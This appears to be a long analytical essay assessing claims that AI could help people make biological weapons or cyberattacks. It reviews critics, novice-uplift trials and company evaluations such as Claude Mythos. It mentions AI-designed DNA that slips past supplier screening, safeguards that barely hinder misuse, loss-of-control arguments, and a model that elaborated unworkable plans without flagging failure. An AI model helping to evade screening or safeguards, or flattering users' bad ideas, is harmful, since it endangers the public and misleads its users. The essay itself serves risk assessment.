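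Transformer finds some reassurance in the nearly 10,000 doctorates that American universities award in biology and biomedical science each year. Despite all these experts, the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. That could be because hardly anyone wants to use such weapons, or because, as Amodei argues, skilled people have too much to lose. We could only tell which by seeing what unskilled people do once they have the ability.

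The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a better reply than Amodei's own. He accepts that serious attempts are rare and usually incompetent. But the damage from such attacks follows a power law, with a very few doing nearly all the harm, so the first competent attempt might be a catastrophe. This argument holds even if there are few would-be killers. Even a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, which would justify considerable spending on precautions. It would not mean that an attack is likely, and Amodei states early in his own essay that he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

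### Mirror life

Amodei gives mirror life as an example of what much stronger AI might make possible. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars, as Think Global Health explains. A mirror organism would reverse both. Amodei worries that the enzymes that break down dead and living matter would not fit its molecules. It might then spread without limit and crowd out other life, in the worst case all of it.

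The concern comes from scientists. In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, though they said nobody was about to do so, according to Stanford University (2024). They emphasised that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts, whereas Amodei emphasises indigestibility. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said they did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively, IFLScience reports. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

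Amodei suggests that an AI model far more capable than those of January 2026 could shorten the time until a mirror organism can be built, and help someone build it. He offers no evidence for this beyond the general progress of AI. The example also fits badly with his argument about motive, because a mirror organism that destroyed all life would kill its maker, and very few people can want that. Even Aum expected its own members to survive the apocalypse.

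An accident seems easier to imagine. Some scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria out of curiosity and as a source of medicines, and checks designed to catch terrorists would not have stopped them. The 38 researchers therefore recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. No one had a mirror organism to sell at that point, which makes restraint much easier than it is for AI companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

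### Critics who worry more about loss of control

Zvi largely accepts the biological argument. His main complaint is that the essay plays down loss of control, which Amodei calls "autonomy risks", a phrase Zvi says "sounds very nice and civilized". He wants Amodei to say plainly that AI might take over or that everyone might die. He also says that Amodei imagines AI as a country of geniuses but goes no further, although such geniuses would quickly build something more capable than themselves.

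Amodei says that people more worried about AI than he is base their case on an AI fixed on a single narrow goal, whereas real models have turned out to be psychologically complex. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, called this a common misconception in a post that Zvi quotes, arguing that an AI with a hundred goals would have as much use for power as an AI with one. Zvi also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof by requiring critics to prove that a project will destroy the world before its developers change course.

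This objection has some merit. Amodei faults pessimists for treating "a vague conceptual argument" as definitive proof, but his own case about biology rests on a plausible story, a few historical examples and the size of the possible loss. He accepts that kind of reasoning as grounds for serious measures against misuse. But he is objecting to the claim that disaster is inevitable, and he calls loss of control a real risk. For both dangers, he proposes first requiring companies to disclose how they test their models and what they find, then passing stricter laws if the evidence gets worse.

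The disagreement matters most for whether to slow AI development. In January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because rival companies or authoritarian states would keep developing it. Zvi took this as a commitment to keep racing. Eight months later, Amodei asked for such a slowdown.

Amodei fears that competing companies will drop their classifiers to save money, and he doubts that most kinds of international cooperation on AI can work. But even in January he made a partial exception for biological weapons. Countries have already banned them by treaty, and he thought there was "some chance" of worldwide restraint because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

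## What other AI leaders have said about misuse, and who disagrees

Other heads of AI companies share Amodei's fear of an engineered pathogen, though they have mostly expressed it in interviews. Axios journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and nearly all name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Outsiders can't check those private answers, so the leaders' public statements matter more.

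### Altman on cyberattacks and open models

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected their upcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk under the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that the executives were especially worried about people who do not really understand what they are doing. That September, Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that someone could misuse AI to engineer a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, according to Storyboard18.

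In April 2026, he discussed OpenAI's proposals for the economy and government in a filmed Axios interview, *OpenAI's warning*. He expected significant threats from cyberattacks within a year, and agreed that a world-shaking attack in 2026 was "totally possible". He gave no date for biological threats. He thought companies could contain them with careful training and classifiers, as long as the most capable models stayed with "pretty responsible companies". But he said open models that are very good at biology were not far off, and that terrorist groups might then use one to create a new pathogen. He did not think this would remain theoretical for much longer.

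Better safeguards at OpenAI won't stop a dangerous model that no company controls, so Altman asked for "societal resilience". In cybersecurity, this means that governments, security firms and the big platforms use AI to secure their systems before attackers can exploit them. For disease, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that helps trusted developers build defences. The programme followed GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biological research. The remedy is sensible, but it also creates demand for OpenAI's products.

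Altman remained lukewarm about binding rules. He listed auditing frontier models among the more complex questions and said, "We don't want to overregulate". Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics called OpenAI's proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". When the interviewer asked why the government should not nationalise the AI companies, Altman replied that the United States had to build superintelligence in line with democratic values "before somebody else does", and that a government project probably would not manage it. He used the race between states to argue for leaving the work to private firms.

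### Hassabis on what comes after cyberattacks

At the SXSW festival in London in June 2025, Hassabis told CNN that misuse and loss of control were both important risks. In the interview, which Egypt Independent carried, he asked how to restrict bad actors' access to powerful systems.

In May 2026, shortly after Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Hassabis said Google was "definitely" wrestling with the same problem. But he did not think it was necessarily the most sobering one. He predicted in Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) that AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within a year to a year and a half, a period that ends in late 2027. Even then, the forecast will be hard to judge, because almost any help with any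 of the four kinds of weapon would count as acceleration.

Altman was talking about the nearest danger and Hassabis about the gravest, so they do not really contradict each other about which comes first. They differ more over remedies. Hassabis wanted all the leading labs to develop monitoring systems and other tools during what he called "the most voracious competition in tech history". One example in the article is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of deception. That helps mainly against loss of control, because a model that assists a terrorist may not be deceiving anyone.

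In June 2026 both men joined Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta in signing an open letter to Congress that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and asked for more safeguards. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents the letter as a truce between fierce competitors. Wang's signature is the most surprising, because Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. They may have changed their minds about the evidence. Meta had also become much less open with its models by then, so it had less to lose from a warning that is often used to argue against open models.

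Some researchers share the worries in the letter, which came from people who sell AI. Axios describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks. They gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would produce a catastrophe by 2030, and another 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both figures assume efforts to reduce the risk; without those efforts, the chances rise above 20%. The figures are not estimates of the chance of an engineered plague, because the researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

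### "It doesn't help"

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks these warnings are badly exaggerated. In March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a growing number of studies suggested a language model doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon if they already have a search engine and a library. He also argued that instructions alone aren't enough to build a weapon. He said he could give 50 experienced engineers precise instructions for a rocket engine, and they would still blow up a dozen before one worked.

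He also said that nobody, not even a country, had ever used biological weapons, because countries could not protect their own people. The anthrax letters show that this is wrong. His explanation works well for most governments, but less well for a cult that wants the world to end.

His first reason is much weaker now, because the studies he had in mind tested models from 2023 or early 2024. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists in spring 2025 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting designed to be hard even for experts with internet access. His second reason is better supported, since a later trial found that a model did not significantly help novices with the laboratory work itself.

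LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and by 2026 he was executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week that year, he said the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes were "very widely overstated". He argued that language models can invent things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Elsewhere, he said, they are good at storing knowledge and "regurgitating it at the right time".

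But an attacker who gets stuck halfway through copying a known pathogen needs the right fact, not an invention, and LeCun says the models are good at supplying facts. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thinks AI that matches people across the board is decades away. He may be right, but this only partly addresses the warnings about misuse, because a model can answer a virologist's question well without being able to do everything else a person can.

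### The case for open models

More broadly, LeCun argues that restricting AI would do more harm than the misuse it prevents. He expects AI assistants to supply most of what people read and learn, so if a few companies in the United States and China own all the assistants, they will influence every country's culture and politics. Open models let other people build their own assistants. He told Fridman about an Indian project to make Meta's Llama 2 speak all 22 of the country's official languages, and about a researcher in Africa who wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal who have no doctor.

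At the UN he compared limits on access to limits on the printing press and called them "medieval obscurantism". "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said of the limits on Anthropic's strongest models, according to TechCentral.ie. He accuses companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports from a technology fair in Paris.

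Amodei has called open source a "red herring", on the grounds that a language model is opaque even to people who have its files, according to Fortune (2025). That does not answer LeCun. People in India can adapt a model to their languages without understanding how it works inside. (So, unfortunately, can people who want to remove its safeguards.)

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that open models are safer. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he says outside researchers can inspect an open model, expose its weaknesses and build defences, whereas a world that depends on one model has a single point of attack. He wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone, then test it and fix problems quickly. A year earlier, he had said of closed development, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe" (Fortune, 2025).

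This argument is strong for software, where finding a flaw usually lets someone repair it. It is much weaker for biology, because learning that a model can help make a virus does not protect anyone from the virus. LeCun's prediction that "my good AI" will stop "your bad AI" is also weaker for biology, because a defender's AI might design a vaccine in days, but getting it to people would still be slow.

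Huang also said that holding Mythos back achieves little because "open models are available anyhow". The argument gets stronger as open models catch up, but even a delay of months gives defenders time to prepare. Open models are also available only because their makers chose to release them, so their availability doesn't show that releasing the next one is acceptable.

Hassabis is somewhere in between. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that Google was a "huge proponent" of open source, which makes progress faster, but he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing what others give away.

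A compromise may be possible. David Manheim, a biological risk researcher, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of a model's training data. He thought this would make models very hard to misuse, though somewhat less useful for research. An open model trained this way could still work in 22 Indian languages, but its medical advice might be worse. Somebody could train the missing material back in, but they would need data and skill. LeCun might not object in principle, since he told Fridman that open systems should have a minimum set of guardrails that everybody would agree on.

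### How hard is the laboratory work?

LeCun cited biologists for his second reason, and many of them do say that practical skill is the real barrier. As Transformer puts it, all the textbooks in the world cannot teach a theatre student to measure out exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it. The objection is most convincing for a whole weapon, which would take many such steps. To use made-up numbers, someone who gets each of ten steps right four times out of five will get through all ten only about one time in nine.

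In October 2026, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, scientists at the nonprofit SecureBio, published a reply titled *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty, and they estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each one.

| Skill | Time to learn |
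|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and working without contamination | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment, scale or organisms | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

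They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic skills and that many procedures still work despite a fair amount of error. A beginner can also repeat a failed step, which the calculation above doesn't account for. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer living systems each year.

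The estimates are plausible, and they weaken the idea that laboratory work is beyond ordinary people. The most important claim, about the simplest path, is also the hardest for the public to check, because a full description of that path would help an attacker. SecureBio's work also gives the organization a reason to take the danger seriously.

Their argument also implies that something other than a lack of basic skills has prevented attacks, since hundreds of thousands of people would already have those skills. Perhaps hardly anyone who has them wants to kill, or perhaps attackers lack something else, such as materials, secrecy or the judgement to see why an attempt is failing. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and still sprayed a liquid that had not harmed its mice. AI might supply some of that judgement, so its effect could be larger at the bottom of the table than at the top. But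 the SecureBio scientists think an attacker may not need that judgement.

### Are present defences enough?

Quite a few scientists think so, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). One test result supports them. Many suppliers of custom DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and an attacker might ask an AI model to disguise an order. Transformer reports that when Anthropic tested this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, models could design DNA that slipped past the screening or DNA that fitted together properly, but none could reliably do both.

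Screening was still voluntary, and it stops only people who order from suppliers that screen. Other defences had weakened. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the agencies that track disease and fund much of the country's medical research.

AI's abilities in biology are also changing quickly. In a March 2025 report, the National Academies judged that current or near-term AI tools could help design toxins and other biological molecules, according to a University of Cambridge summary. The report treated the design of entirely new viruses as a separate question. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus, according to Bettelheim and Owens. An expert team's success is weak evidence of what an amateur could do, but it suggests that a judgement that defences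 are adequate may not stay true for long.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons are "demonstrably effective". Governments that wait for such proof may not get it until an attack happens. Huang, by contrast, told Axios (2026) in July 2026 that policymakers should not restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised, and that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". He thought scaring people away from AI was the greater danger.

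Huang objects to limits on AI models, so his objection does not apply to DNA screening, disease surveillance or stockpiles of protective equipment. Surveillance and stockpiles, unlike screening, would also help in a natural epidemic. Someone who finds Amodei and Altman unconvincing could still support all three measures.

### What an insider's word is worth

Company leaders do know things that others don't. Altman said in the April interview that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 many months before its release, and that few people knew about it. In September 2026 he asked the public, through Axios (2026), to "take our word for it" that OpenAI would soon have far more capable models. The public can test a claim like that when the model comes out, but it cannot easily test a claim that a model would help a terrorist, because companies withhold the details of their biological tests.

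A chief executive can learn from staff that a model answers hard questions about viruses, but that alone does not show whether a beginner could use the answers. Hassabis is the closest to the subject. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, though this does not make him an expert on weapons or terrorists. His warning also goes somewhat against his interests, because he runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that had just raised $2.1 billion and could suffer from strict controls on AI in biology.

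The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked in September 2026 whether the warnings were accurate, a way to raise share prices, or a distraction from AI's other problems. She answered in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle. The dissenters also have interests. Huang said some companies want regulations "to their advantage", but he also told Axios that free AI "should be great for chips", which Nvidia sells. LeCun's company is betting that language models will be replaced by a different kind of AI, so it suits him to say that language models are not very smart. These interests are a reason to discount both sides' claims, but they aren't evidence of who is right.

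Agreement among rivals is some evidence, but five signatures on a letter are not five independent observations, because the signatories have similar information and may all benefit from the same policies. Changes in what a single company says about its own models may be more informative. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach its high-risk threshold, and in December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. OpenAI set that threshold itself and decides when a model has crossed it, so outsiders can't treat the announcement as a measurement. But they can test how much a model helps untrained people with harmless laboratory tasks.

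## Trials of whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology

In February 2026 two teams published trials whose results seem to conflict. In one, beginners working in a real laboratory were no more likely to finish the work with AI than with the internet alone. In the other, beginners working on hard biology problems at a computer did several times better with AI. Both teams used much the same AI models, from around mid-2025, so the apparent conflict must come from the tasks, the people or the statistics.

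### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population, so the participants were probably more able than the average person Amodei imagines a model coaching.

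The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to reach set goals without instructions or help from staff, and could try as often as they liked. They chose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and GPT-5 from its release in August. No classifiers blocked their questions. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

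The five tasks involved no dangerous pathogen, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the team chose its main measure, which was the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
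|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better. The interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. It includes 1 in every row, so chance could explain each difference.

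AI came closest to making a clear difference in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded, compared with 63% of the others (a ratio of 1.28, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63). The team tested several outcomes without correcting for their number, so one result of this size could be due to chance. But AI users also generally got further. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks listed before the total in the table into 22 steps, and a larger share of AI users than of the others completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA.

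In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a useful one.

The trial could not give a more precise estimate because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for such trials, a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 350 people in each group.

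The team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process, so even those who finished did not show that they could make a virus independently. But an attacker could study at home, ask others for advice and work for longer than eight weeks, which participants could not do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial, and AI companies have an obvious interest in a reassuring result. But the team had registered its main measure beforehand and judged the samples blind, which left little room to skew the result. After the trial ended, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus.

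### Hard questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. "Dual-use" work can serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means on a computer. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests.

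Ten participants came from fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they worked mainly on short questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long exercise each, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many questions to 13 hours for the longest exercise. AI users could consult o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models, including Claude Opus 4 once it came out halfway through the trial.

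Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so AI users gave about 3.4 times as many right answers. At a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to 2.4 to 5.3 times as many.

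The effect of AI was still large. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. On a test of basic molecular biology, experts without AI scored about 33% and novices with AI about 25%.

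The participants without AI got most of the questions wrong, even though they had the whole internet and plenty of time. This weakens the objection, made by LeCun and others, that AI adds little to what a search engine provides. The answers may well have been online, but beginners could not find them or did not recognise them.

The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests, because only ten people did the six sets that were not programming exercises. Participants also knew whether they had AI, some had experience testing AI models, and a few found published test questions online. AI made no clear difference on the longest exercise, in virology, where its users scored 53% and the others 58%. The team suspects that giving everyone the central scientific paper on the subject removed much of AI's advantage, since nobody had to search for the right source.

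In the same trial, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the figure includes anyone whose questions no safeguard would have blocked. A question about why an experiment failed, for example, looks much like one from an honest student. When the team gave the long virology exercise directly to four models, two refused most or all of it.

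### Why the results differ

The trials counted success differently. On the computer-based questions, participants earned credit for each right answer, and a wrong answer affected only that question. In the laboratory, someone who completed two of the core tasks and nearly finished the third counted as a failure on the main measure. A wrong choice of material there could also waste days, so a model that was usually right might still leave its user stuck.

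Hands-on skill is part of the explanation, but perhaps a smaller part than sceptics expected. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which is supposed to require a practical feel learned from a mentor. This fits the SecureBio scientists' estimate that beginners can learn basic techniques in weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show techniques that are awkward to describe.

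Assembling DNA gave people more trouble. Much of that work is deciding which pieces and materials to use, and according to Hong and colleagues, the models often got these choices wrong. AI users asked for their first materials sooner than the others but obtained the correct ones at about the same rate. So some of the failure in the laboratory came from a lack of knowledge, which better models might correct even if people's manual skills didn't improve.

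Users also failed to draw out what the models knew. In the computer trial, models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the novices with AI 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to see what was going wrong. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, gives this as a reason why such trials may understate what AI can do. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)

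But people who exchanged more text with the models, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. AI users became somewhat less convinced that it was useful between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Low statistical power accounts for some of the remaining gap. Only nine people finished the laboratory sequence, and the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a ratio of 2.62. The computer trial's interval starts at about 2.4. The two ranges barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the results conflict less than "no effect" and "four times as accurate" suggest.

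### What companies have measured

Amodei's statement that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success is probably based on a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they dealt with the key steps.

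In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can greatly shift the average. A plan that earns twice as many marks is not necessarily twice as likely to work, because one serious mistake can ruin it. If this was the trial, "likelihood of success" overstated what Anthropic had measured. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 is below Amodei's range, although its uncertainty interval includes a doubling.

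The Future of Life Institute recorded no such trial at the six rival companies it assessed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though they may have run trials they didn't publish. Government evidence was also limited. Hong and colleagues found few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, and those they cite, including work by the British government's AI Security Institute, were very small, short or both.

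In April 2026 Anthropic published more detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview. It asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a full plan for making a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt. The 12 biologists who used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures. They did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet, but no plan was complete, and the best had two critical failures.

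Biologists who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. This difference doesn't show that Claude had got worse, because each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. The exact size of the later improvement is also uncertain. Mythos Preview did about as well when it worked alone, averaging 4.0 critical failures over five attempts.

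In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without saying it would fail. This is a particular problem for novices, who may not recognize that the idea is unworkable.

These trials provide little direct evidence about untrained people, although a novice is unlikely to regularly produce a sound plan where biologists with doctorates could not. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

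By June Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as if it had that ability, and in July it did the same for Claude Opus 5. This is a precaution and does not mean that anyone has watched a beginner succeed.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that that version probably stays below the higher threshold. ("CB" stands for chemical and biological.) But it criticises Anthropic for relying on the opinions of a few experts and for disclosing no independent check of its conclusions.

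### How far later models have moved

Models have improved a great deal on written tests since the two February trials collected their data. On the virology troubleshooting test, where experts scored 22% and novices with mid-2025 models scored 28%, Anthropic measured 48% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for Mythos Preview. There is also some evidence of progress on DNA assembly, the task where novices got poor help from models. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes GPT-5 working to make such a procedure more efficient over several rounds of real experiments. The biosecurity company Red Queen Bio collaborated on the work, so the study shows what a model can contribute when competent people run the experiments.

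However, high test scores have been a poor predictor of what novices can do with a model's help. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, which had already outscored most expert virologists on a written test. Scores have risen since then, which makes a larger effect on novices more likely, but nobody can calculate the size of that effect from the scores.

New laboratory trials would help, but they are slow. METR says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The author thinks finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than cost, and suggests holding one about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative.

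### The verdict on the 2023 forecast

Amodei's forecast now looks premature. He warned that between July 2025 and July 2026, AI without safeguards might fill in "all the missing pieces" of biological weapons work.

On the broad reading, the forecast comes true only if AI makes untrained people capable of the whole process. The laboratory trial ran almost entirely within the forecast period and found nothing like that. Even with equipment and materials provided, about 95% of the AI group did not complete the core tasks. But the trial tested models from the start of the period, and no repeat with the much stronger models of mid-2026 seems to have been published.

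On the narrow reading, the forecast concerns only the information that a model gives. In April 2026, three months before the forecast period ended, Mythos Preview's plans still contained several mistakes that would have ruined the attempt. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 arrived before the period ended and may have done better. Anthropic's decision to treat them as dangerous is consistent with the forecast coming true late in the period, but does not show that it did.

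Amodei correctly predicted the direction of progress, since models could fill in many more of the gaps in 2026 than in 2023. The computer trial also supports his claim that models can give beginners knowledge they would struggle to find on Google. But nobody has publicly shown that this knowledge is enough for an untrained person to do the work.

AI may help people more if they already have some training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, and that trials with novices are therefore the wrong way to measure the danger. This is a good reason to test skilled people as well. But it doesn't support the broad reading of Amodei's forecast, because he feared that many more people would become capable of an attack.

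His phrase "substantial risk" is harder to judge. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Before the laboratory results came out, their median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

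Those who answered again afterwards lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A large outbreak meant one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including outbreaks from laboratory accidents. This low estimate does not refute Amodei's forecast, which was about what people would be able to do.

To settle the broad reading, a team would need to repeat the laboratory trial with a leading model from July 2026, without its safeguards, and with novices who had practised using it. The team could do this years later if someone had kept the model. The tasks should include the planning and preparation that the 2025 trial left out, again with harmless substitutes. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%.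 About 55 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference that large. The broad forecast would have failed if the two groups' success rates were within a few percentage points of each other in a trial with several hundred people in each group.

Independent specialists could settle the narrow reading of Amodei's claim by asking the same unguarded model for a complete plan, checking every step and publishing only the number of critical failures. If they repeatedly found none, Amodei would have been right about the missing pieces, even if most beginners still could not put them together.

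## The warning about cyberattacks and the attacks of 2026

Events have tested the warning about cyberattacks far more than the warning about biological weapons. Criminals and spies attack computers every day, so if AI makes their work easier, victims and investigators notice within months.

The predictions varied in strength. In April 2026 Altman expected significant threats within a year and thought a world-shaking attack was possible before the end of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for cyber defence, had made a narrower forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, so systems without the latest security fixes would come under attack more often. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform attack and defence in months, "not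 years", according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

By early December 2026 the NCSC's forecast looked right. No attack on the scale Altman had in mind had come to light.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited it to private testing by selected users, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CPO Magazine reports that Mythos and similar models quickly uncovered scores of unknown flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed for a decade or two.

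A model that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first. If defenders have it some months before attackers have anything as good, they can repair the worst flaws. This head start matters only if attackers eventually get such a model.

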